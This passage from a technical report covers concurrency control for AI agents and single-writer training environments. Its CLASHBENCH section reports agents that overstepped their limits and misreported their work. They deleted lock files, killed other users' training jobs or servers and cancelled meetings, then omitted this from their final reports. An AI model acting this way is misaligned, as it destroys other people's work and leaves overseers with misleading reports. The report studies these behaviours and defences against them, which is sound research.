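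But the agent had checked Room 4 at 11:00, not Room 9. The PATCH would have combined the organiser's room with the agent's time, which nobody had chosen or checked together. If the organiser had moved the review to 15:00, the PATCH would have moved it back to 11:00, an ordinary lost update on a single field. A list can also count as one field, so in the ticket example, a partial update containing the agent's new list of tags would also have erased the fraud flag.

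D2iQ's *Conflict Resolution* makes this point about Kubernetes, where clients that patch an object either compete with each other or have to include resourceVersion. Adding a version check to a partial update catches all the cases above, since the tag covers the whole record, but it also rejects writes after changes that don't matter. fulfillmenttools warns that its background processes can change a version number without a client request, so an agent that rereads the record may find no change relevant to its task.

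### What to do after a rejection

A 412 means the agent's copy is out of date, but it doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters. The agent has to read the record again, compare the new copy with the one it worked from, and decide whether its original reason for writing still holds. If it does, the agent should merge its change into the new copy and send that with the new tag. In the calendar example, the correct response depends on what the organiser did.

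| Organiser's change | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Added a note to the description | Move the meeting to 11:00 and keep the note |
| Moved the meeting to Room 9 | Check that Room 9 is free at 11:00, then move the meeting |
| Moved the meeting to 15:00 | Write nothing, because the clash at 10:00 is gone |
| Cancelled the meeting | Write nothing and tell the user |

Software could handle the note automatically by applying the agent's change to the new copy. The other cases require knowing why the agent wanted to move the meeting, and the service doesn't have that information.

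When a conditional write fails because its tag is out of date, a client might send the same request again, as it might after a network fault. According to http.dev's *If-Match*, this fails identically every time because the old tag will never match again. The retries waste time but do no harm.

The other shortcut is worse, because it works. The agent fetches the event, takes the new tag "v8" from it, and attaches that tag to its old request:

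```
PUT /events/budget-review
If-Match: "v8"

{"title": "Budget review", "start": "11:00", "room": "Room 4"}
```

The tag is current, so the service accepts the write, and the meeting moves back to Room 4. This is the lost update the check was meant to prevent, delayed by a few seconds, and the log now shows a successful version check. A matching tag proves that the client obtained the current version, but not that it took the contents into account.

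People sometimes overwrite another person's edits on purpose. When the editing software that Nielsen and LaLiberte describe detects a conflict, the user can either download the new version and merge the edits, or override it. If the user overrides, the program resends the old text under a condition that lets it through. This is reasonable when a person knows that someone else has edited the document and decides to replace it anyway, but an agent that overrides by reflex hasn't made that decision.

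Services can make it easier for clients to handle conflicts carefully. *HTTP Semantics* says that a 409 response should include enough information to recognise the source of the conflict. *412 Precondition Failed*, a guide to that status code, shows how a client can ask for the rejection to include the current record. This saves a request and would put the new values in an agent's context when it needs them. After a successful write, the client should keep the new ETag from the response, because its next write will fail if it sends the old one. Gardener's *kubernetes clients* recommends this for programs that manage clusters.

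Retries need a limit. During an incident averaging one edit a minute, an attempt that takes two minutes succeeds only 14% of the time, and three such attempts all fail 65% of the time. If the agent rereads and merges after a rejection instead of starting over, and each retry takes only ten seconds, the chance that all three attempts fail drops to 2%. Google's sample code for Calendar counts its attempts and fetches the latest version of the event after a 412.

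Kung and Robinson used the term "starvation" for a transaction that fails repeatedly. Their remedy was to let that transaction run while the database shut out all other writers. A calendar service is unlikely to do that for one client, so an agent that reaches its retry limit should usually report the conflict to a person. If the service supports locks, the agent could also try to lock the record.

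### Tools that hide the token

All of this assumes that the agent can see the token and send it back. That depends on the wrapper, the function a developer writes around the service's API to serve as the agent's tool. A typical calendar wrapper, update_event(id, fields), accepts the event's identifier and the new values but no version, so even an agent that understands concurrency can't make the write conditional.

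The wrapper might simply leave out If-Match, and then the last write wins. It might also include the check in a way that defeats it:

```
def update_event(id, fields):
    event = api.get(id)
    event.data.update(fields)
    api.put(id, event.data, if_match=event.etag)
```

This function fetches the current event, changes only the requested fields, and sends a conditional write. The tag comes from the function's own read, milliseconds before the write, rather than from the read that the model based its decision on. The check therefore almost never fails, and it misses any change made during the two minutes of reasoning. If the organiser has moved the meeting to 15:00 in that time, the function moves it to 11:00 and returns success.

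A better pair of tools would return the version with the event and require it for updates, as in update_event(id, fields, version). If the versions differ, the tool should return the current event to the model instead of retrying by itself. Alternatively, the wrapper could store the tag of the copy it last returned to the model and attach it automatically, so the model wouldn't have to copy strings. In both designs, the tag identifies the version of the data that the model read.

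Tokens also get lost before they reach the model. Quoderat's *REST, the Lost Update Problem, and the Sneakernet Test* (2007) argued that version information belongs in the record rather than in an HTTP header. This is a good idea for tool environments too, because many tool wrappers pass on the body of a response and discard the headers. Google Calendar and Kubernetes keep the token in the record, where it is more likely to reach the model. A developer trimming fields to save context space could still easily remove it, because an etag looks unnecessary.

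It is unclear how often published tool servers drop the token. The nearest evidence concerns the APIs themselves. API Evangelist's *If-Match* counts 76 providers that declare the header, in a catalogue of 8,764 specification files. This understates how many services check versions, because it omits those that put the token in the record and those that support If-Match without listing it. But developers can generate tools from specification files, and if a file doesn't mention If-Match, the generated tool will probably lack a parameter for it, even if the service supports the header.

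## Locks, and what agents do when someone else holds one

An agent that relies on conditional writes learns of a conflict only when it tries to write, after it has done the work. With a lock, the agent claims the record first, and nobody else can change it until the agent releases the lock. If the refund agent had locked the support ticket at 14:00, the colleague could not have added the fraud flag until 14:02, and the agent's copy would have stayed correct until then. The drawback is the colleague's wait, which grows to half an hour if the refund needs a manager's approval.

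### Exclusive and shared locks

*The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a lock service that Google built for its own programs. Either one client holds a lock exclusively, to write, or any number of clients share it, to read. Databases have similar locks, and according to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*, most commands take the ones they need automatically. But the database releases those locks when the transaction ends, usually long before the agent writes, so an agent needs a lock that lasts from one request to the next.

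Chubby's locks are advisory, so a lock conflicts only with other attempts to take the same lock. A program that never requests the lock can still change the file. Burrows rejected mandatory locks partly because Chubby's locks often protect data in other services, which Google would have had to modify, and partly because administrators sometimes need to access a locked file. An advisory lock works only if every writer uses it, so in the ticket example the colleague's browser would have had to request the same lock as the agent.

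### Leases

If a program crashes while holding an ordinary lock, other programs may wait forever for it. A lease solves this by expiring. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, used leases to protect computers' local copies of shared files. The server would not change a file until every leaseholder had agreed or its lease had run out.

Short leases reduce the wait after a crash, while long ones need fewer renewals. In the file system that Gray and Cheriton measured, a ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent to 10% of what it was without leases, and longer terms gained little more. The holder can't use quite the whole term. If the server grants a term *tₛ*, the message takes *m* to travel and *p* to process at each end, and the clocks may disagree by *ε*, the holder can safely rely on

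*t* = max(0, *tₛ* − (*m* + 2*p*) − *ε*)

For two computers on one network, those deductions are milliseconds, but an agent may think for longer than the entire lease term. By default, Chubby extends a client's lease by 12 seconds at a time, and a software library renews it in the background. A developer could do the same for an agent by having the surrounding software renew the lease while the model reasons, but the renewals would show only that this software is still running. If the model is stuck in a loop or waiting for an approval that nobody will give, the lease never expires, and the other writers are no better off than with an ordinary lock.

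### When an agent's reasoning outlasts its lease

Kleppmann (2016) explains why a lease can't protect data by itself. A program may pause for longer than its lease, for instance while its runtime reclaims memory, and then write without realising that the lease has expired. Checking the expiry time just before writing doesn't fix this, because the pause can come between the check and the write. The network can also delay the write, as in an incident at GitHub that held up packets for about 90 seconds. Conventional programs rarely pause that long, but two minutes of reasoning is normal for an agent.

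The remedy is a fencing token, a number that increases every time someone acquires the lock. The holder sends its number with each request, and the storage service rejects any request whose number is lower than one it has already received. Suppose two agents edit a file of website settings, using 60-second leases and the token numbers from Kleppmann's example.

| Time | Event | Lease holder | Highest token the storage service has seen |
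|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Agent A takes the lease, gets token 33 and reads the file | A | 33 |
| 14:01:00 | A's lease expires while A is still reasoning | Nobody | 33 |
| 14:01:05 | Agent B takes the lease, gets token 34 and reads the file | B | 34 |
| 14:01:25 | B writes with token 34, and the service accepts | B | 34 |
| 14:02:00 | A writes with token 33, and the service rejects the write | B | 34 |

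Without the tokens, A's write would have erased B's, even though both agents had used the lock. After the rejection, A has to take the lease again and then proceed as it would after a 412.

The agents need to send the token with their reads too. Suppose B's read had carried no token and A's write had arrived at 14:01:15. The service would not yet have received a number above 33, so it would have accepted the write. B, still working from the older file, would have erased A's change ten seconds later. Kleppmann therefore recommends sending the token with every access made under the lock. In Chubby, a storage server can instead check whether another client has since taken the lock.

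Fencing works only if the storage service checks the tokens. Burrows considers this a small change that adds one parameter to the request and one "if" statement to the file server. Hazelcast, a data platform, has a lock that issues such tokens. etcd, a store for cluster configuration, comes with two small programs that reproduce the expired-lease failure and the fix. For services that can't check tokens, Chubby has a "lock-delay", which prevents anyone else from taking a lock for up to a minute after its holder fails or becomes unreachable. That is long enough for most late messages, but not for an agent that reasons for two minutes after losing contact.

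A fencing token changes only when somebody takes the lock, so it doesn't replace a version token. If a colleague edits the settings file by hand without taking the lock, the highest number stays at 33 and the agent's outdated write goes through. An ETag would catch that edit, but it covers only one record, while a single lock can cover several, such as every entry in the hospital rota. Where people and agents write to the same records, an agent should send the version token even when it holds a lock.

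### Deadlock

Locks can also cause deadlock, in which each holder waits for a lock that another has, so none of them can continue. For example, one agent locks a calendar event and then needs the meeting room, while another has locked the room and needs the event. The usual way to prevent this is to make every agent take locks in the same order. If both agents must lock the event before the room, the second waits for the event before it has locked the room, so the first can lock both.

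*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on a classic deadlock puzzle by computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. When five copies of a model acted simultaneously without exchanging messages, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in 13%. With 20 or 30 episodes per model, GPT-5.2's rate is not distinguishable from that of the random agents.

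The same Gemini model stopped deadlocking when the prompt included a rule that even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Three rounds of messages before each move also brought the deadlock rate to zero, but one round hardly helped (87%). The benchmark counts a deadlock as soon as every fork is in use and nobody can eat, although a philosopher could still put one down, so some of these deadlocks might have resolved themselves. These are 2025 models, and the result is stronger evidence of missing conventions than of inability, since the model could follow a suitable rule once it had one.

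### Locking, restarting and notifying compared

Databases commonly use two-phase locking, in which a transaction takes a shared lock before each read and an exclusive lock before each write, and holds them all until it finishes. This guarantees serializability but works poorly for agents, because they read so much before they write. If two agents have each read the whole cluster, they block each other as soon as both try to change something. When Lyu and colleagues ran the canary case from the second section under two-phase locking, the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds, and the software undid one agent's work and started it again. The two tasks took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents took turns.

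Lyu and colleagues compared five methods on ten workloads. They took five tasks from a simulated office and five from a benchmark of cluster repairs, then wrote a second task that conflicts with each one. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran every pair ten times per method. A trial passed if its final state met hand-written conditions for serializability. The cost column shows how many tokens the models processed, relative to taking turns.

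| Method | Speed | Text cost | Conflicts per trial | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1× | 1× | None | Reference |
| No coordination | About 1.5× | About 1× | Ignored | 13% of trials passed |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | Substantially higher | 0.81 deadlocks | Far better than no coordination |
| Abort and retry | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 aborts | Far better than no coordination |
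| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | Handled by notices | Within 5% of taking turns |

Abort and retry is optimistic concurrency control applied to an agent's whole task. On these workloads it was slower than running the agents one at a time. Yang and colleagues also expect both classical methods to suit agents poorly, and suggest developing models whose reasoning other software can interrupt.

The comparison covers only tasks written to collide. On the busy support ticket from the first section, each attempt has a 9.5% chance of running into a change, so an agent that starts over whenever that happens needs 1/(1 − 0.095), or about 1.1, attempts on average. That is a tolerable amount of extra work, about 10%, and restarting is much simpler to implement than CoAgent.

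CoAgent's protocol relies on the model to repair its own work:

1. Before the agents start, the software puts them in an order. The result must match what they would have produced by running one at a time in that order.
2. The agents then work simultaneously, and most of their writes take effect immediately. Each tool that makes such a write has an undo function.
3. When an agent reads something, the software leaves out any changes by agents that come later in the order.
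4. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the software adds a notice with the new value to the later agent's context. The later agent decides whether the change matters and redoes only the steps it affects.
5. If an earlier agent's write arrives after a later agent's write to the same record, the software can undo the later write and put both in the right order.

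An action that nobody can undo, such as a payment, has to wait until every earlier agent has finished.

Each agent receives notices only about changes made by agents earlier in the order, because two-way notices can go on forever. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 8, and one agent must set *x* to half of *y* while another sets *y* to half of *x*. With two-way notices, each writes 4, learns that the other number is now 4, writes 2, and so on. With one-way notices, the first agent sets *x* to 4 and receives no notices. The second sets *y* to 4, learns that *x* is now 4, changes *y* to 2 and stops. Running the agents in turn also gives *x* = 4 and *y* = 2.

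In the canary case, the second agent finished its repair 6.4 seconds after the change that triggered the notice. The two tasks took 32.8 seconds, only a second longer than the uncoordinated run that ended with the wrong image.

The guarantee holds only if each agent can do its task correctly alone, every read and write goes through a tool that declares what it touches, and the model judges the notices correctly. In 5 of the 100 trials, the model misjudged whether a notice mattered. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make this mistake less often.

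The assumption about tools is harder to satisfy outside an experiment. A colleague who edits a ticket in a web browser isn't included in the order, and the agent isn't notified of the edit unless the ticket service reports it to CoAgent. The experiment also doesn't test whether agents look for changes themselves, because the software alerted them to changes that could matter.

### Agents that take what another task is using

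Instead of waiting for a lock, an agent with enough access can delete the lock file or stop the program that created it. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take such actions when an existing task holds a resource they need.

The benchmark contains 268 cases, 248 on computer systems and 20 from daily life, such as room bookings and family calendars. Each runs in its own isolated environment. An existing task starts first and does useful work, and then a user asks the agent for something that needs the same resource. For every case, Xie and colleagues checked that the requested task works when the resource is free, that the existing task interferes with it, and that the requested task works once the existing task releases the resource. One program tests whether the agent did what the user asked, and another tests whether the existing task is still healthy.

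The experiment covered 30 combinations of 17 models and three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode), which are the software that runs a model as an agent. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its task and the existing task failed its health check, an outcome this report calls a takeover. A language model read the complete record of each run and classified 57.1% of runs as deliberate interference, including failed attempts.

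| Type of conflict | Example | Deliberate interference | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name collision | Two programs need the same network port | 84.0% | 48.6% |
| Overwrite | A settings file that anyone can replace without an error | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| Lock or lease | A database write lock, or another person's reservation | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| Quota | Disk space or memory on a graphics processor (GPU) | 51.0% | 46.5% |
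| Shared capacity | Processor time, where each task slows the other | 27.3% | 13.9% |

The overwrite cases most resemble lost updates, since the agent can replace another task's data without any warning. A lock provides a warning, and deliberate interference was less common when there was one. However, takeovers were equally common in both groups. The tasks differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a lock, but these locks clearly offered little protection.

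Most of the interference came from agents that had seen the conflict. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and interfered deliberately in 68.5% of those. In one run, the version-control program Git reported that another process was using its lock file, index.lock. The agent wrote "Let me clear the lock file and try again", deleted the file, and took over. In another, a user asked for a room with eight seats, and Qwen3.8-Max cancelled a recurring team meeting to get the only suitable room.

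In 65.6% of the runs where agents reported the conflict to the user, they interfered before the user had decided. They stopped and left the decision to the user in only 19.4% of those runs.

### Differences between models

Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rates overall and Qwen3.8-Max the highest, both in Claude Code. The table shows them alongside several other combinations.

| Model and harness | Locks: deliberate | Locks: takeover | Overwrites: deliberate | Overwrites: takeover | All cases: takeover |
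|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 21.6% | 35.1% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 25.2% |
| MiniMax-M3, Claude Code | 23.7% | 36.8% | 57.8% | 39.1% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, Codex | 26.3% | 36.8% | 62.3% | 54.1% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, Codex | 56.8% | 59.5% | 65.1% | 57.1% | 45.9% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 42.1% | 60.5% | 68.3% | 53.3% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 63.2% | 71.1% | 76.2% | 60.3% | 53.8% |
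| Qwen3.8-Max, Claude Code | 66.7% | 73.3% | 68.9% | 68.9% | 61.2% |

In the lock cases, every model in the table has more takeovers than instances of deliberate interference, so some of the existing tasks failed without any action that the judge considered intentional. A check at the moment of writing might have saved those tasks, but better intentions wouldn't have.

Newer models are not consistently safer. All three GPT-5.6 models had fewer takeovers than GPT-5.5, but in Claude Code the takeover rate rose from 33.0% for GLM-4.7 to 38.3% for GLM-5.2 and 47.3% for GLM-5.3. Part of that rise may reflect ability, since a run counts as a takeover only if the agent also completes its own task. Deliberate interference, which counts even if the agent doesn't complete its task, fell from 52.5% to 44.0% and then rose to 56.6% across the same three models. The newest models in the study date from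 August 2026.

The harness matters too, though it is hard to say how much. The same model made different decisions about interfering in Claude Code and OpenCode in 17.9% of matched cases, but Xie and colleagues usually ran each case once per condition, so some of this difference is probably chance.

### Telling agents to leave other work alone

Xie and colleagues repeated the runs with two added instructions. One described the environment as shared and asked the agent to avoid affecting existing processes or workloads. The other described it as isolated and authorised the agent to stop local processes if necessary. For the lock and overwrite cases, the rates averaged over the 30 combinations were:

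| Measure | Asked to protect other work | No added instruction | Authorised to stop processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks: deliberate interference | 43.3% | 52.5% | 62.9% |
| Locks: takeover | 48.6% | 54.5% | 61.1% |
| Overwrites: deliberate interference | 65.0% | 69.4% | 74.5% |
| Overwrites: takeover | 51.9% | 54.3% | 59.6% |

The request to protect other work had about twice as much effect on locks as on overwrites. The request's wording may explain this, since an agent that replaces a settings file may not think of that as affecting a process. Across all five types of conflict, takeovers fell by 5.9 percentage points, to 38.2%.

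After receiving the request, Claude Sonnet 5 never deliberately interfered in a lock case, but 16% of those runs still ended in a takeover.

The increase in interference under the other instruction shows that agents respond to permission, which is what we would want. The judge counted interference whether or not the agent had permission, so an agent that stopped a process with permission may have behaved properly.

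### What the final message leaves out

A judge model also examined the agent's final message for takeovers in which the interference was deliberate. In 31.9% of them, the agent reported success without mentioning the conflict or what it had done about it. The rate was between 31% and 33% under all three sets of instructions.

GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, had to start a training job on a GPU while a model server was using most of the GPU's memory. It stopped the server. In its final message, it reported the training losses, the memory in use and the location of the output files, but not that it had shut down someone's server.

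Xie and colleagues call this "deceptive concealment", a stronger term than the test supports. The judge looked only for an omission in the final message, so an agent that had mentioned the conflict in an earlier progress update would still count. An agent may leave out the server because it is summarising the result the user asked for. The motive makes little difference to the server's owner, because nobody knows that the server needs restarting. The omission is also a problem for developers who monitor agents by reading their final reports.

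### How far the rates apply to ordinary use

These percentages don't measure how often agents damage other people's work in practice. Xie and colleagues present the benchmark as a stress test. They built every case to contain a conflict and discarded any in which the existing task didn't get in the way, so the results don't show how common conflicts are. If one task in a thousand involved such a conflict, a takeover rate of 44.5% would mean about one takeover in 2,250 tasks.

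The agents could also run their tools without a user's approval. A user who had to approve each command might have rejected the one that stopped the model server. But the agents could have ended their runs with a question or a report, so the set-up doesn't fully excuse them.

Telling agents that the environment was shared prevented only about an eighth of the takeovers, so the main cause was probably not that agents thought they had the machine to themselves. Some may still have thought so, since the standard instructions didn't mention sharing and the assumption is sensible in many isolated environments.

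In some cases, doing what the user asked was almost certain to cause the damage. One user asked for a new secret key in the settings of a program that receives messages from other services, while the running program still relied on the old key. Claude Sonnet 5 replaced the key and confirmed that a message signed with the new one got through, but the running program then failed its health check. Many human engineers would have done the same, although a careful one would have mentioned the running program. Cases like this make the overwrite rate harder to interpret than the lock rate, because in the lock cases the agent has usually had to bypass an explicit claim.

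### When to break a lock

Breaking a lock is sometimes right, because a program that crashes can leave behind a lock file that waiting won't clear. Git's error message includes advice to delete index.lock if an earlier process has crashed. The agent needs evidence of a crash, though, and most of the available signs are ambiguous.

| Evidence | What it suggests | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
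| The lease has expired | The holder has stopped renewing it | The holder may still be working |
| No process on this machine has the ID recorded in the lock | The holder has crashed | It may be running on another machine |
| The holder is idle | Nobody needs it at the moment | It may be waiting for requests, like the model server |
| The holder's files or logs are growing | The holder is alive | Little |
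| The owner says the task can go | The agent may break the lock | The owner may not know who else depends on the task |

Agents in ClashBench sometimes called a resource stale when the evidence suggested it was in use. GLM-5.3 had to publish a short audio file at a path where a recorder was still writing. It read the existing file after the file had grown, called it "a stale 148000-frame placeholder", and replaced it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B first described the memory in use on a GPU as stale, then identified the two training jobs that were using it and killed both.

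*LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses software, rather than the model, to decide whether an agent may act on a resource that another task is using. The software records which task is using each resource and checks each action before it runs. It blocks an action that would break a healthy task unless the agent has specific permission for that resource, but lets the agent take over from a task that has crashed. Where possible, it offers an alternative, such as a different port.

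LeaseGuard was tested on 60 conflicts with two very small models. With only a prompt asking them to preserve existing tasks, the models broke those tasks in 73.3% of runs. With LeaseGuard they broke none, and the share of runs in which both tasks succeeded rose from 21.7% to 91.7%. The absence of broken tasks depends little on the models, because fixed rules make the decision. It should carry over to larger models only if every action goes through the software, and an agent that can type commands directly into the system can bypass it.

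An ordinary lock made no difference in the same experiment. It made agents take turns submitting their actions, but an agent that had waited its turn could still kill someone else's process. Relying on lease expiry alone also failed, because LeaseGuard let another agent destroy a healthy task's work when the task missed a renewal. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the software needs either reliable renewals or a separate check that the holder is still alive.

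How sure an agent should be that a job is dead before breaking its lock depends on how much time each mistake would waste. Suppose asking the owner takes ten minutes, and killing a live training job wastes six hours. Breaking the lock saves time on average only if the chance that the job is alive is below 10/360, or about 3%. Even then, there is good reason to ask, because the agent's user saves the ten minutes while someone else risks losing the six hours.

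An agent that has correctly identified an abandoned lock can still do damage by removing it. Suppose agents A and B both find that a lock's holder has crashed. A deletes the lock, takes a new one, and starts work. B, acting on its earlier check, then deletes A's new lock and takes its own. Both now proceed as if they had exclusive access. B acted on a stale read, and the remedy is again a conditional write that deletes the lock only if it is still the one the agent inspected. Kleppmann recommends the same check for releasing a simple lock, with the service deleting the lock only if its stored value matches the client's.

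## Why synthetic tool environments have only one writer

An agent working in a real service shares it with colleagues, automations and lock holders, but the environments in which agents learn to use tools usually have none of these. Training on real services is hard, partly because reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) takes thousands of attempts. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many services have no public API and that using them at this scale is prohibitively expensive. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that network delays can destabilise training. A language model can simulate the service by making up each response, but its responses may contradict one another. Many developers therefore have a model write the service as an ordinary program with its own database.

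### How a model builds an environment

Wang and colleagues call their pipeline Agent World Model. It produced 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks, most of it written by GPT-5 in this order:

1. Scenarios. Starting from 100 popular websites, the model describes 1,000 apps whose users mainly create, read, update and delete records.
2. Tasks. It writes ten tasks for each app, such as adding the song "Blinding Lights" to an existing playlist called "Driving Vibes".
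3. Database. It writes a schema, which lists the tables and columns that the tasks require, and fills the tables with sample records.
4. Tools. It specifies the tools and then writes them as a Python program. The average program has about 2,000 lines and 35 tools.
5. Verifiers. For each task, it writes a function that compares the database before and after an attempt. During training, a language model reads this comparison along with the record of the attempt and decides the score.

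The pipeline runs the code it generates and returns any errors to the model, which gets up to five tries. The whole process costs about $57 per 100 environments.

The tasks come before the database, and Wang and colleagues tell the model to create only the tables and tools that the tasks need. An agent working alone can finish every task without a version number, so the model has little reason to add one to the database.

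During training, each attempt gets a fresh copy of the database and its own server. The training software restores the original records afterwards, so every attempt at a task starts from the same state.

SynthAPI, the pipeline in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026), orders the steps differently. The model first lists everything a user can do in an app, then writes the data model and the tools, and finally writes the tasks, each with a solution. The pipeline keeps a task only if the verifier rejects the starting database and accepts the one the solution produces. Szot and colleagues made 458,752 tasks in 64 apps this way. They vary the starting database for the same instruction and add irrelevant records as distractors, which gives the agent plenty of variety at the start of a task, but none arises while it works.

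Xu and colleagues divide the work among three agents. One searches the web for documentation of real services, one writes the database and tools, and one tests them and reports faults. This pipeline starts from real documentation, so it is more likely to pick up details such as version fields.

*ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds 804 environments from recordings of agents using tools, many of them on real services. Each environment groups tools that agents used together, and has a database only if those tools change data. Tools that need no stored state, such as web search, return the recorded answers, so an agent that repeats a recorded search gets the same result however long it waits. The recordings could include changes by other people, but *ToolSpace* keeps a task only if its sequence of calls runs again from the initial state and passes every check. A task that depended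 on somebody else's unrecorded edit would probably fail.

### Reproducible results

Developers want an environment to behave the same way every time. They can then run one solution to confirm that a task is solvable, repeat a failed attempt to find a bug, and give two models exactly the same test.

Szot and colleagues state that SynthAPI is deterministic, meaning the starting database and the agent's actions fully determine what happens. The apps include messaging services, but a reply can arrive only if one of the agent's own calls creates it. The agent's instructions include a warning that the user may have changed things before the task began. This gives the agent a good reason to read the records at the start, but not to read them again later.

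Some pipelines even make stored values independent of the real time. *BehaviorPilot* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instructs the model that tools must not use the time or random numbers to generate the values they store. In its airline example, the program computes a booking's ID from the contents of the request, and the booking time from the ID. Two agents that make the same booking in separate copies of the environment get the same ID and booking time, even if they book hours apart.

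*STT-Arena*, the benchmark in which circumstances change during a task, starts from the same kind of environment. Its pipeline removes unsafe and non-deterministic constructs from the generated code before adding the events that disrupt the agent's plan. It then checks that each event occurs exactly as scheduled.

If a simulated colleague always adds the fraud flag right after the agent first reads the ticket, the task is still fully reproducible. The need for reproducible results explains why developers leave out writers whose timing or choices vary between runs, such as a real person or a second language model, but not why they leave out scripted colleagues. The absence of other writers seems to be a by-product of isolation and determinism more than a separate decision.

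### Comparing attempts at the same task

Wang and colleagues train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at each task. The method scores each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. A completed task earns a reward of 1, a partly completed one earns 0.1, and most failures earn 0.

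Attempts at the same task can't share a database. If 16 agents all tried to add "Blinding Lights" to the same playlist, the first to finish would complete the task for the other 15. Wang and colleagues therefore run 16 separate copies of the environment for each of 64 tasks, or 1,024 at a time.

Papers on agent training usually use "concurrency" to mean that many isolated environments run at once. Wang and colleagues write that isolation stops "concurrent rollouts" (single attempts at a task) from interfering with one another. Although 1,024 agents write at once, each has its own database, so no agent sees another's edits. A system that supports thousands of parallel environments may still have only one writer in each.

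Random outside changes would also make the comparison noisier. Suppose all 16 agents handle a refund the same way, without rereading the ticket before they pay. In four copies, a simulated colleague happens to add a fraud flag between the check and the payment, and those attempts fail. The average reward is 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.43, so the 12 successful attempts get an advantage of 0.58 and the four failures get −1.73, even though every agent did the same thing. Without the colleague, all 16 would have earned the same reward, and the group would have had no effect on training.

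Agents could still learn despite this noise, but they would need more attempts. Over many groups, good and bad luck would average out, and agents that reread the ticket would earn more reward than those that didn't. A developer could also reduce the noise by making the same change in all 16 copies. Since the attempts proceed at different speeds, it would be best to trigger the change by an action, such as the first read of the ticket, rather than at a set time.

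The argument applies less to SynthAPI, because Szot and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning for their main experiments. They had a stronger model attempt each task up to four times and trained smaller models to imitate its first successful attempt. This method doesn't compare attempts within a group, but the environments still had only one writer.

### Verifiers that credit every change to the agent

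A verifier that inspects the database usually assumes that the agent caused every difference between the starting state and the final one. The verifier for the "Driving Vibes" task relies heavily on this assumption, because it mainly checks whether the song was missing from the playlist at the start and present at the end.

| What a friend does during the task | What the agent does | The verifier's signal |
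|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Adds the song | Added |
| Adds the song | Nothing | Added |
| Removes the song after the agent has added it | Adds the song | Not added |

The signal is wrong about the agent in both cases where the friend intervenes. The language model that decides the final score also reads the record of the attempt, so it might detect that an agent did nothing. It would be less likely to detect that the friend removed a song, because the friend's edit doesn't appear in the agent's record.

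Xu and colleagues base part of their reward on whether the final database is equivalent to the one a reference solution produces. With a second writer, there may be no single correct final state. If the second writer adds a fraud flag before the agent pays a refund, the agent should hold the money, but if the flag arrives after the payment, the agent has done nothing wrong. A verifier that checks for one fixed result would misjudge one of these cases.

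Other tests also penalise side effects. For example, Szot and colleagues check whether their agents reach the goal without making unintended changes. A verifier that applied this rule by comparing two databases would penalise the agent for an edit someone else made.

SynthAPI already has much of what a developer would need to support more than one writer. Its tools can reach the database only through four functions, which create, read, update or delete records, and the environment logs every call. If each log entry also included the writer's identity, a verifier could separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. A developer would still have to define the right outcome for each order of events, which takes more work than writing down one expected state.

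### Recovering from a crash

Long training runs crash, and the software has to resume interrupted attempts without corrupting them. In *Belayer*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a recovery system for agents that work in containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and running programs. The median attempt they measured took 461 seconds, so restarting from the beginning can waste several minutes. Even rare faults affect many attempts, because each attempt has many steps. When Zhou and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 0.5%, about 9% of attempts had one.

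Belayer saves checkpoints while the model is generating its next response, since the environment is idle then. Each checkpoint contains the files and the state of the running programs, and Belayer pairs it with the model's context from the same step. This pairing is essential because if Belayer restored the environment from step 10 but kept the context from step 14, the context would describe four steps of work that no longer existed. It would also contain stale reads that the training system itself had created.

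Zhou and colleagues limit their guarantee to containers that prevent the agent from writing anywhere else. They cite security, because nobody has vetted the actions a model generates. The guarantee doesn't cover setups with writable remote services. If an agent had issued a refund through an outside payment service, restoring the container wouldn't reverse it, and a repeated attempt could pay the customer twice.

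A service with other users would be even harder to restore. Returning the whole ticket desk to its state at 14:00 would undo the agent's work, but it would also erase the fraud flag that the colleague added at 14:01. A scripted colleague would avoid this problem if its program and data were inside the container, because the checkpoint would include both. The need for recovery is therefore a strong reason to keep real shared services out of training, but only a weak reason to exclude simulated colleagues.

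Belayer is also only indirect evidence about tool environments. Zhou and colleagues tested it on mathematics and software engineering, where the state is mostly files and processes. An environment with a small database is much easier to copy.

### What the generated services leave out

A generated service has no other writers, and it may also lack the features that real services use to manage them. Wang and colleagues print their prompts and a shortened program for an app modelled on Spotify. Huang and colleagues print parts of an airline service and a banking service. The table covers only what is printed in these papers.

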